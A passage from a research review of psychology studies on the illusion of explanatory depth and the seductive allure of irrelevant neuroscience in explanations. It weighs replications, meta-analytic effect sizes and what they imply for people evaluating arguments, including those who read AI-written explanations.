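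In a larger study, *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 US residents to explain political policies instead of devices. Average rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7, so people lost some, but not all, of their confidence.

### Why mechanisms are easier to overrate than facts

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as cooking pasta). This suggests that the illusion is not just general overconfidence, which should affect all four about equally.

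They suggested that people notice a device's visible parts and overlook the hidden ones. Someone looking at a zipper sees the teeth and the slider, and may not realise that they can't say what the slider does to the teeth. People may also mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday language encourages this mistake. A person with a new Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions for connecting a phone, not an account of short-range radio waves. A high first rating may therefore be a fair rating of how well someone knows what the device does or how to use it, rather than how it works.

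People can also test their knowledge of facts more easily than their understanding of how things work. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Brazil either comes up with a name or doesn't, but it is less clear when an explanation is complete. "The slider pushes the teeth together" explains part of how a zipper works, and people notice what is missing only when they face a further question, such as why the teeth then stay together.

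Later researchers have proposed other causes, which *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reviews. People may mistake access to knowledge, for instance through a phone, for knowledge of their own. They may also overrate their understanding of subjects they feel they ought to know about. In one study, people overrated their grasp of inflation more than their grasp of the stock market, and they considered it more socially desirable to know about inflation.

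### Explaining a zipper and doubting snow

Ratings are usually thought to fall because people discover specific gaps in their understanding. They start to explain the zipper, find that they don't know what the slider does, and lower their rating. Since that gap has nothing to do with how snow forms, their rating for snow should stay the same. Meyers and colleagues tested this prediction in three preregistered experiments with people recruited online.

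In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for both the device they had explained and the other five. The drop did not detectably depend on how similar the devices seemed.

The second experiment, with 327 people, added a control group whose members copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings of their own understanding also fell, about half as much as the explainers' did. The third experiment, with 264 people, covered zippers, speedometers, snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal immigration. Trying to explain one of these again lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the others, and the explainers' ratings fell more than the copiers' did.

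Part of the drop therefore comes from answering the same question twice. People tend to rate themselves higher the first time, and they may take the repeated question as a hint that they exaggerated. Earlier studies with control groups had usually found no such drop, and this one was very small (d = 0.10). But the effect of explaining is also small, and the first experiment by Fernbach and colleagues had no group that rated twice without explaining, so some of its 0.37-point drop may also come from rating twice.

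The second experiment provides only weak evidence that explaining a device lowers its rating more than simply rating it twice does. Meyers and colleagues report p = 0.046 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.09. The evidence that explaining one device lowers the ratings of others is much stronger (p < 0.001), partly because each person rated five unexplained devices, and an average of five ratings is less noisy than a single rating.

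Meyers and colleagues offer two alternatives to the idea of specific gaps. People may hold a separate illusion about each subject, but take failure on one subject as a sign that they know less about the others. Or they may be overconfident in general, with no special illusion about mechanisms, and any failed explanation reduces that overconfidence.

Both alternatives assume that people feel they have failed, but some results don't fit that assumption. In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works then rated their understanding of speedometers higher and their understanding of everything else lower. The same happened with snow. Only about 20 people explained each subject, so this may be due to chance. However, Meyers and colleagues also cite an unpublished 2015 study by Roeder and Nelson, in which explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do, lowered people's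 ratings of other subjects about as much as explaining harder things did.

A simpler possibility is that writing any explanation reminds people how much a full explanation requires, so they judge all their knowledge by a stricter standard. Meyers and colleagues tried to prevent this in the second and third experiments by telling participants at the start that understanding meant being able to explain the chain of causes. But reading that definition may change people's standards less than trying to write an explanation does.

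The drop in ratings shows that people changed their minds, but a second rating made by a stricter standard is not necessarily more accurate. To find out whether it is, researchers have to compare the ratings with some measure of what people know.

### Whether explaining policies moderates political opinions

Fernbach and colleagues (2013) mainly argued that people hold extreme political views partly because they think they understand policies better than they do. If so, trying to explain a policy should make their views more moderate. The claim about moderation is separate from the one about rated understanding and has a much worse replication record.

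The policies included a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and a higher retirement age. Participants rated each from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and the researchers measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint of 4, so it ranged from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who stated their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. The other 111 stated their positions only afterwards and averaged 1.19. This second group matters because people who state a position twice may feel they ought to soften it after a poor explanation.

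The second experiment compared 47 people who explained how policies work with 65 who listed reasons for their position. A reason can appeal to a value or a rule, so people can give one without knowing how the policy works. Only the people who explained became more moderate in their positions. The paper reports the difference between the groups as significant at p < 0.05, but its test statistic, F(1, 110) = 3.90, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.051.

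In the third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to an organization that campaigned on the policy they had just written about. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. The experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so the difference may have arisen because listing reasons made people more committed, not because explaining made them less so.

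*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio did confirm that justifying a belief strengthens it, which makes it more plausible that listing reasons produced the difference in donations.

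Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, tested 5,139 people in Hong Kong in the years after its political conflict. People who had set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions. The study covered more controversial policies, and describing how such a policy works may easily turn into defending one's own side. This is one of the two replications that FORRT lists, both recorded as failures. *I Know That I Know Nothing*, by Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, reports a preregistered experiment with 296 people that also found no support for a related idea, that exposing the illusion would make people less prejudiced against those they disagree with.

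Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, has proposed a narrower claim. He and Vives reported in 2022 that explaining moderates people's views only on issues they judge by consequences, not on those they judge by values they refuse to trade off. This could explain why the effect is hard to find on the most heated subjects. It explains Crawford and Ruscio's results less well, because they closely repeated experiments on taxes, pensions and carbon emissions, which many people judge by consequences. Unless people have come to see these policies as matters of principle since 2013, the narrower claim predicts an effect that two fairly large studies did not find.

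People can lose confidence in their understanding of a policy without changing their opinion of it. Their opinion may never have depended on knowing how the policy works. Someone who opposes a higher retirement age because it seems unfair can learn that they don't understand pension finance and still think it unfair.

### How felt understanding stops readers from checking

The illusion of explanatory depth makes readers overrate their own understanding. It indirectly affects how they judge an argument, whereas belief, repetition and clear print can each make the argument or its claims look better. A reader who feels they have understood has no reason to reread a step, look up a premise or ask a question.

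Suppose an evaluator reads 40 flawed arguments, checks only those that feel unclear, and finds the flaw in 80% of those checked. If half of the arguments feel unclear, the evaluator checks 20, catches 16 and accepts 24. If a neat summary at the end of each argument makes only a quarter of them feel unclear, the evaluator checks 10, catches 8 and accepts 32. The quality of the reasoning and the evaluator's skill at checking are the same in both cases.

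Rozenblit and Keil suggested that the illusion may stop people from seeking deeper understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on people who ask chatbots for personal advice, makes the same argument about language models. A model can present a problem as a tidy chain of reasons and consequences, with examples close to the user's own life, and users who feel that the matter is now clear are less likely to check the advice elsewhere. This is plausible, but the essay does not measure how often people check.

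### Rated and tested understanding after reading an explanation

In the original experiments, people overrated what they already knew. Evaluators, however, have usually just read someone else's account of the subject. The illusion can mislead them only if reading that account raises their sense of understanding more than their actual understanding.

Measuring how much people overrate their understanding requires a test as well as a rating, preferably on the same scale. For example, researchers can ask people how likely each of their answers is to be right, then compare the average estimate with the share they get right. If an explanation raises confidence from 60% to 75% and accuracy from 55% to 60%, people have learned something, but their overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 15. If a study reports only the ratings, readers cannot distinguish growing overconfidence from a real gain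 in understanding.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw charts and images meant to show why an AI system made a particular prediction, some with an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The increases were larger for people with less experience of such charts. The rise in perceived understanding statistically mediated the rise in trust, as one would expect if people trust what they feel they understand. But both measures came from the same people's ratings, so something else, such as liking the text, could have raised both.

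*Irresponsible Counselors* describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people read supposedly understandable explanations of an AI system's behaviour. The participants felt they understood the behaviour, but they did poorly when they had to predict what the system would decide in new cases.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reached a more favourable result with a similar test. People saw a language model's answer to a question, with or without the model's explanation, and predicted how it would answer an altered version of the question. The explanations made people both more confident and more accurate. Without an explanation, people tended to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. The explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the first answer was wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered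 the questions. These results show that when an explanation makes people feel they understand more, the feeling is not in itself a sign of an illusion.

Even scientifically accurate explainer videos can lead learners to overestimate what they have understood, according to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025). An experiment it cites found that people learned equally well from text and from video, and were equally convinced that they had understood, which is evidence against some researchers' view that moving pictures are to blame. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* offers a reason that applies to both formats, which is that learners who can follow the observable events assume they also understand the underlying mechanism. Irrelevant neuroscience can also make people feel that they understand more.

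How much people overrate their understanding probably depends on how it is tested, and these studies don't give a single figure. Someone who has read a good account of how vaccines work may recognise true statements about them but be unable to say what would happen if one step failed. An evaluator needs something closer to the second ability, because finding a flaw in an argument means working out what follows if a premise is false.

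### Explaining an argument back

If trying to explain a device lowers people's confidence that they understand it, asking evaluators to explain an argument in their own words might expose what they have missed. It might also improve their understanding, since people often learn more by explaining a text to themselves than by reading it twice.

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 512 people. Each person read two circular explanations, one with added technical terms. For example, one explanation attributed greenhouse gases from landfills to chemical changes in food waste. Its technical version named hydrolysis and acidogenesis without saying what they do. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was on a seven-point scale, wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon, and then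 rated the originals again.

People rated the technical versions about 1.1 points higher than the plain ones before writing, and about 0.5 points higher afterwards. They also rated how good another person would think their own explanation was. After writing, this rating fell by 0.42 points where the original had contained technical terms and rose by 0.17 where it had not. A general loss of confidence cannot explain this, since the same people became less confident about one topic and more confident about the other. On this point, the result supports the idea of specific gaps better than the experiments by Meyers and colleagues do.

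Cruz and Lombrozo then had 421 other people rate many of these explanations, to see whether the writers had judged themselves correctly. The researchers had predicted that people who read technical terms would overrate their own explanations, but the writers underrated them in every condition. Explaining did improve people's sense of which of their explanations were better. More than three quarters of the explanations written after reading a technical version left out the technical terms. For these, the correlation between the writer's rating and other people's ratings rose from 0.06 before writing to 0.16 afterwards. For explanations written after reading a plain version, it rose from 0.15 to 0.30. Even a correlation of 0.30 is weak, since it means that one rating accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. This analysis was also exploratory, and the raters were not experts, so their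 ratings do not test whether the writers had understood.

A quicker check is to ask the reader a specific question, like the ones Rozenblit and Keil used. In another of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, half of the 1,026 participants read circular explanations and half read complete ones that described the mechanism. All then tried to answer a question that only the complete explanations had covered. The table shows the average satisfaction ratings implied by the coefficients of their statistical model.

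| Explanation | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, plain | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Circular, with technical terms | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Complete, plain | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Complete, with technical terms | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The question reduced the advantage that technical terms gave to circular explanations from about 1.0 point to 0.5, but it did not help people tell complete explanations from circular ones. Among the texts with technical terms, complete explanations scored 0.7 points higher than circular ones both before and after the question. Among the plain texts, the difference shrank from 1.4 to 1.2. People also reported more gaps in the complete explanations after the question, even though these contained the answer. In the terms used for belief bias, the question seems to have made people stricter about technical texts without improving discriminability.

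Greater doubt can also make people more willing to rely on someone else. Meyers and colleagues describe their earlier study, in which people who had tried to explain something, even how a helicopter takes off, moved their opinions on economic issues further towards the consensus of economists than towards that of the public. This is sensible if the economists are right, but an evaluator who has just found a subject harder than expected may also be more inclined to accept an argument because its author sounds like an expert.

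Explaining an argument back is better at exposing gaps than wrong steps. A reader of the "proof" that 2 = 1 can correctly explain what each line does, including the one that divides both sides by a − b, without noticing that a − b is zero. To find the mistake, the reader has to ask why each step is allowed. The reader also has to be asked for an explanation rather than reasons to agree, since justifying a belief tends to strengthen it.

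A language model can prompt users to explain a topic themselves. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) had people discuss a topic with a language model and then judge 14 statements about it. People seemed to understand more when the model was instructed to involve them in building the explanation. The results hint that they did better the more the model encouraged them to explain things themselves, but it did so inconsistently, and the evidence is a correlation. The model may have prompted mainly people who were already following well.

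Meyers and colleagues think that the loss of confidence after explaining is probably short-lived, and it may not extend to subjects that people first consider afterwards. An evaluator who explains one argument in the morning may be no more careful with the next one that afternoon, so evaluators would have to explain each argument they judge. That takes time, and some people will avoid the work. In Meyers and colleagues' second and third experiments, fewer people finished the explaining task than the copying task, which suggests that some gave up when they had to write an explanation.

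## Irrelevant neuroscience and other reductive detail

Readers who cannot judge whether an explanation works may still recognise that it sounds scientific. Many people find explanations of human behaviour more satisfying when they include neuroscience, even if it has no bearing on the point. Psychologists call this the seductive allure effect, which Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues first demonstrated in 2008.

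### The original experiments

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues described 18 findings from psychology and wrote four explanations of each. One finding was the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know. The table paraphrases its four explanations, which Väth and colleagues reprint with slight edits.

| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
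| Without neuroscience | People have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others | People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves |
| With neuroscience | Brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge; people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others | Brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge; people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves |

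The added sentence gives the location of some brain activity, which doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know. Everyone already assumes that some part of the brain is active when people think about their own knowledge.

Eighty-one novices, 22 students from a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. All three groups rated the good explanations above the circular ones. Neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, but not experts' ratings. Experts found good explanations with neuroscience less satisfying than good explanations without it.

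The students seemed even more attracted to neuroscience than the novices. A little training might make people more vulnerable, but the difference could also come from the design of the experiments. Each novice saw only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it, while each student saw both and could compare them. Later research suggests that comparison makes the effect larger. The sample of 22 students is also too small to show whether training matters.

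Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* praises the study but objects that nobody knows whether such differences on a rating scale are large or small. It also warns that a result can appeal to readers because it confirms what they already thought. Many scientists already suspected that brain scans impress the public too easily, so belief bias may have helped the study's reputation.

### Length, jargon and a direct choice

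In the 2008 experiments, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without it. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, therefore wrote long and short versions of each explanation. They lengthened the versions without neuroscience by adding empty psychological wording, and shortened those with neuroscience. They tested 381 undergraduates and online workers, using four of the original 18 findings.

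| | Average rating with the feature | Average rating without it | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rather than circular | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| Contains neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Long rather than short | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Irrelevant neuroscience and greater length each raised ratings independently. Both effects were small, and empty padding raised ratings about as much as neuroscience did.

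The neuroscience effect was also uneven across the four findings: clear for two, weak for one, and slightly negative for the last. That last finding was about seeing and imagining objects. Its good and circular explanations differed by only a few words, and many participants could not tell them apart.

Another experiment tested whether technical terms cause the effect. Some participants read about "brain scans" and a "visual area", while others read about fMRI scans and named parts of the brain. Both versions received an average rating of 0.29. Plain references to the brain were therefore enough to produce the effect, and technical terms did not increase it, although jargon from outside neuroscience may work differently. Explanations that did not mention the brain averaged −0.03, but this comparison is weaker evidence because those ratings came from participants in the earlier experiment.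 The new experiment also excluded 50 people who failed an attention check.

In a third experiment, 260 people saw a good explanation beside a circular one and chose the more satisfying one or said they were equally satisfying. They chose the good explanation 64% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72% when both did, and 52% when only the circular one did.

If neuroscience stopped people from noticing circularity, they should have chosen worse when both explanations contained neuroscience, but they did not. It seems instead to make an explanation more appealing, which can make up for poor quality. In the terms used for belief bias, it works like a response bias and does not reduce discriminability. The experiment had no condition in which only the good explanation mentioned the brain, so it can't show whether neuroscience makes good explanations more appealing to the same degree.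 The drop to 52% came mainly from the undergraduates. Among the online workers, adding neuroscience to only the circular explanation did not significantly increase how often they chose it.

Participants also gave reasons for their choices. When neuroscience was present, 58% of these reasons mentioned the brain, and 84% of those treated it as a merit. One person wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others noticed the problem and complained that naming the frontal lobe only identifies where the processing occurs. Some people, then, knowingly treat neuroscience as a sign of a better explanation, and can state and defend that rule.

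### A preference for more basic sciences

Scientists often explain something in terms of a more basic level, for instance an animal's behaviour in terms of its hormones. Such explanations are often good, so people may come to like this kind of explanation even when the lower level explains nothing. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether the allure of neuroscience is an example of this wider preference.

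They ordered six fields from social science through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They wrote good and bad explanations for 24 phenomena, with and without reductive detail, meaning information from a more basic science. For example, they added chemistry to biological explanations and physics to chemical ones. In physics, they added references to smaller particles or more basic forces.

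One item was about why male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, bob faster when they see another male. The good explanation was that they are defending their territory and bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad explanation was that they are looking for mates and bobbing is common in the mating season. The versions with reductive detail added that aggressive behaviour is associated with high testosterone.

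Experts confirmed that the extra information explained nothing further. But the bad explanation did not mention aggression, so adding the sentence about testosterone also hinted at the right answer. Readers who rated that version higher may have been responding partly to the hint.

Each of 259 people rated 12 explanations, either all with reductive detail or all without. The average rating was 1.26 with the detail and 1.04 without it (d ≈ 0.12). The difference between good and bad explanations was about six times as large, measured in standard deviations. When each science was analyzed separately, reductive detail had a significant effect only in psychology. The effects in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience were weaker but in the same direction. In social science, adding psychological detail lowered the average rating from 1.13 to 0.90.

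Among the online workers, reductive detail raised the scores of bad explanations (from 0.52 to 0.99) more than those of good ones (from 1.71 to 1.80). Among the undergraduates, the two gains did not differ significantly. Good explanations may have gained less because they already scored fairly high on a scale that ends at 3.

The participants also rated each field's rigour, difficulty and prestige, which helps test another theory, that people defer to prestigious sciences. Neuroscience scored highest and psychology and social science lowest, with physics, chemistry and biology in between. The theory fits the strongest result, the effect of neuroscience on explanations in psychology, but it fits two others poorly. Adding biology to explanations in neuroscience seemed to raise their ratings, although biology scored lower than neuroscience, and adding psychology to explanations in social science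 lowered theirs, although psychology scored higher than social science.

A preference for reduction cannot explain the social science result either. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations that refer to individual minds, which would fit the public's low opinion of psychology. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

Another theory holds that people intuitively think of the mind as separate from the body, and so find it striking when a mental event turns out to have a physical basis. Weisberg and colleagues cite a study in which people imagined a machine that copies every cell of a person. They usually thought the copy would have the original's scars, but were less sure it would have the original's memories. This theory could explain why the effect is strongest in psychology. Hook and Farah found in 2013 that beliefs about mind and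 body made little difference to people's ratings, but they tested brain pictures, which have little influence on anyone's ratings.

### What readers assume about the writer

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to say only what is relevant. A reader who sees a sentence about the frontal lobe may assume that the writer had a reason to include it, and may supply a causal link that the text does not state. On this account, the effect comes from readers expecting relevance, which writers usually provide but the experimenters did not, rather than from neuroscience dazzling them.

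This would also explain why padding raised ratings in the 2015 experiments. If readers assume every sentence has a purpose, they will think a longer explanation contains more reasons. The researchers also noticed that neuroscience seemed more persuasive when the text gave it a causal role, for instance by saying that a brain area "governed" babies' expectations. For the finding with the weak effect, the neuroscience was in a separate sentence, and participants complained that nothing connected it to the rest.

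That last observation may not hold generally, because Väth and colleagues put the neuroscience in a separate sentence in all 18 items and it still impressed people with little scientific training. A more direct test would be to tell readers that a computer had inserted some sentences at random. If neuroscience still raised their ratings, trust in the writer could not be the cause.

The difference matters for how far to blame the reader, but either way, a circular explanation gets a higher rating than it deserves.

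### Brain pictures

Also in 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that people thought the reasoning in an article about brain research made more sense when the article included a brain image. The claim became well known, partly because colourful brain scans were common in the news.

In 2013, Michael and colleagues published ten replications. They combined these with the original result and found that a brain picture raised ratings by 0.07 points on a four-point scale. This is a standardized effect of about g = 0.13, which gives a random article with a picture a 54% chance of outscoring a random one without. The original study found a larger effect, so including it raises the combined estimate. The same researchers did replicate the effect of neuroscience in text, so their methods could detect this general kind of effect.

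Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, traced the belief that brain images are persuasive to two widely cited studies, and pointed out that the one by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues used no images. They also argued that a brain image can contain information that a plainer figure lacks, so readers who find an article with a brain image more convincing may be responding to evidence.

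Other experiments also suggest that brain pictures add little. Weisberg and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Fernandez-Duque and others in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings, but adding a brain picture did not raise them further. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* discusses a study in which some types of brain image convinced people more than others. That study had no group without an image, so it cannot show that any image was more convincing than none.

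In a 2013 experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, people who saw an article without a brain picture and then a version with one rated the second version about half a standard deviation higher. People who saw the version with the picture first gave the two almost identical ratings (d = −0.02). The picture seems to have raised ratings only when people had already seen a plainer version to compare it with, and readers rarely see the same article both with and without a picture.

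### Satisfaction and agreement

A 2024 meta-analysis of this research by Bennett and McLaughlin covered 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations from people without an advanced education in a relevant field. The average effect was g = 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.31. Väth and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as confirming the effect.

Results varied so widely around that average that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.22 and 0.72. Eight experiments were outliers, five of them with effects between 0.61 and 1.14. Without all eight, the average fell to 0.20 and the plausible range narrowed to 0.00 to 0.40. Bennett and McLaughlin had not planned to remove outliers. Some of the strongest results came from the materials that Weisberg, Keil and colleagues wrote in 2008.

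| Experiments | g | Chance that a random item with neuroscience outscores one without |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Without the eight outliers | 0.20 | 56% |
| Within-subjects designs | 0.28 | 58% |
| Between-subjects designs | 0.18 | 55% |
| Between-subjects, rating satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 | 58% |
| Between-subjects, rating agreement or how convincing the material is | 0.09 | 53% |

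The last four rows exclude the outliers. Bennett and McLaughlin had planned to compare the two designs, but they noticed the difference between outcomes only after seeing the data. Sorting 60 varied experiments in enough ways will produce some grouping that looks meaningful, so the contrast between 0.28 and 0.09 needs to be tested on new data.

Of the 18 experiments that measured agreement, 11 were the brain-picture experiments by McCabe and Castel and by Michael and colleagues. The low average for agreement could therefore reflect the weak effect of pictures as well as a difference between satisfaction and agreement. Pictures are probably not the whole explanation, because the other seven experiments also found little, with effects from −0.08 to 0.12. But the two outcomes are not clearly separate, since the agreement group includes answers to whether an article's scientific reasoning made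 sense, which is close to a judgement of quality.

In 2014, Rhodes and colleagues had people read a news article about a flawed psychological study, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience greatly increased how well people thought they understood the article (d = 0.94) and slightly increased their ratings of its quality. It did not make the article more convincing or affect whether people found the flaw. In 2013, Ikeda and colleagues found that brain images raised people's ratings of their own understanding without improving their test scores. These studies link the seductive allure effect to the illusion of explanatory depth, since readers felt they understood more when they did not.

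Many experiments on satisfaction also gave participants no disputed claim to accept or reject. Hopkins and colleagues, following Fernandez-Duque and others, told participants that all the findings came from solid research and that only the explanations varied in quality. A person can be satisfied with a bad explanation of a true finding without coming to believe anything false. An evaluator who rates an explanation's quality is therefore more exposed to the effect than one who decides whether a claim is true.

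People may be easier to sway when they already lean towards the conclusion. In a 2014 study by Scurich and Shniderman, people rated research with neuroscience more highly when its conclusion matched their prior beliefs. However, the study had no version without neuroscience, as Weisberg and colleagues point out, so ordinary belief bias could have produced the whole result.

Mock trials have had mixed results, and they are a poor test of irrelevant detail because a damaged brain can reasonably make a defendant seem both less responsible and more dangerous. Evidence of brain damage made mock jurors less likely to recommend the death penalty in several experiments, but brain images alone usually left verdicts unchanged. In a 2022 experiment by Perricone and colleagues, neuroscientific evidence led people to recommend longer sentences when the stated purpose was public safety or rehabilitation,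 and shorter ones when it was retribution. Such opposite effects can cancel out in an average even though people are using the information.

### How much of the average to believe

The published experiments show signs of publication bias. They include fewer small experiments that found no effect than expected, and Bennett and McLaughlin found only one significant result among four unpublished studies, one of which was their own (g = 0.04). They suggest the shortage may also have another cause, since 7 of the 11 least precise experiments measured satisfaction or quality, where the effect may really be larger.

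They also calculated that it would take 5,270 missing studies with null results to make the average effect statistically insignificant. This makes it unlikely that there is no effect, but it doesn't show how much missing studies have inflated the average. A true average of 0.10 would also pass such a test if the sample were large enough.

When an experiment had more than two versions, Bennett and McLaughlin compared the two that differed most, such as text plus pictures against neither, which may raise the estimate. But they also averaged over good and circular explanations. If neuroscience helps mainly circular explanations, as the 2008 experiments suggested, the average understates its effect on them, and they matter most for this report.

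### Expertise as protection

Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online study to measure how the effect changes with expertise. Their 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, but the effect shrank and then reversed as expertise increased.

The table shows the size of this shift as the factor by which neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model. A value of 2 means the odds of scoring above any given point on the scale doubled, and a value below 1 means neuroscience lowered ratings.

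| Expertise | Participants | Effect of neuroscience on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

Replacing a circular explanation with a good one multiplied the odds by 2.0. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain therefore had about the same effect on people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma. The figures for single groups are approximate, because they come from a model in which the effect changes evenly from each education level to the next. The groups may also have differed in other ways, such as age.

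Experts resisted the neuroscience, but they were not detectably better than others at telling good explanations from circular ones. Some experts rated circular explanations two or three out of three. Recognising that a sentence about the frontal lobe is irrelevant seems to be a narrower skill than noticing that an explanation explains nothing.

Other results suggest that training can help with circularity too. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six scientific fields. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. That 2.2-point gap is much wider than the 1.2-point gap in the earlier study of undergraduates and online workers. The materials may explain part of the disagreement with Väth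 and colleagues, whose study found small differences between good and circular explanations at every level of expertise.

Expertise also appears to protect people only within their own subject. Scientists from other fields remain susceptible, and an introductory neuroscience course does not help. Apart from expertise, researchers have found no trait that reliably predicts who is susceptible. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test seem about as susceptible as anyone else, whereas more reflective people were less influenced by their beliefs when they judged syllogisms. Readers can find a flaw in a syllogism through careful thought, but they need some knowledge of neuroscience to recognize that a detail about the frontal lobe is irrelevant.

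### Later replications

Before the online study, Väth and colleagues had used the curse of knowledge item in a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one of the four explanations from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience barely changed the rating of the circular explanation (from −0.04 to 0.07) and lowered that of the good one from 0.83 to 0.28. Students in a lecture on that subject may have been wary, and the result concerns only one item. The pattern became stable only after about 400 students, and individual classes of around 50 gave quite different results. The 2008 experiments had far fewer participants, though each rated many explanations.

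In the online study, people's satisfaction with the explanations also varied greatly across the 18 findings, whichever version they read. This variation was about as large as the difference between good and circular explanations. It does not bias the comparison if each explanation appears equally often with and without neuroscience, but it means that an experiment with only a few findings can easily give an unrepresentative answer. Unlike the 2008 experiments, the online study found no evidence that neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones.

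The wider effect of reductive detail has a worse replication record. FORRT's entry on *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (Hopkins et al., 2016) lists one replication, which failed (p = 0.376). That replication comes from *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), a collection of 176 replications by Stanford graduate students, of which 49% succeeded.

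This failed replication is weak evidence. The student's experiment also did not find significantly higher ratings for good explanations than for bad ones (p = 0.062), although that difference was especially strong in the original. An experiment that just fails to detect a large difference is unlikely to detect a much smaller one. The course had tight budgets, and its replications typically had 59 participants, compared with 101 in the originals.

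*Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. It reports three preregistered online experiments that used materials similar, and in some cases identical, to the originals and did not find the effect. An earlier conference report on this work, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), also found no difference between politicised and other topics, or between liberal and conservative participants.

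The conference results by Hopkins and colleagues make these failures less surprising. The estimated advantage of reductive detail was 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval that barely excluded zero (0.02 to 0.42). Even if the true advantage were 0.21 points, a repeat of the same size and precision would find a significant effect only about 54% of the time, and three such repeats would all miss it about 10% of the time. With twice as many participants in each, the chance of three misses falls to about 0.5%.

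### Fading, dependent on materials or overestimated

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be changing over time, but the evidence for a decline is weak. Brain scans were a novelty for many readers in 2008, and the public has since had years to get used to them and to hear that some claims about them were exaggerated. Across the 60 experiments in the meta-analysis, the effect fell by 0.011 standard deviations a year, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.035 to a rise of 0.013. Over 15 years, that interval is consistent with anything from a fall of about half a standard deviation to a rise of 0.2. Replications also tend to find smaller effects than original studies, which can look like a decline even when people have not changed. The Göttingen students showed no systematic trend between 2008 and 2022.

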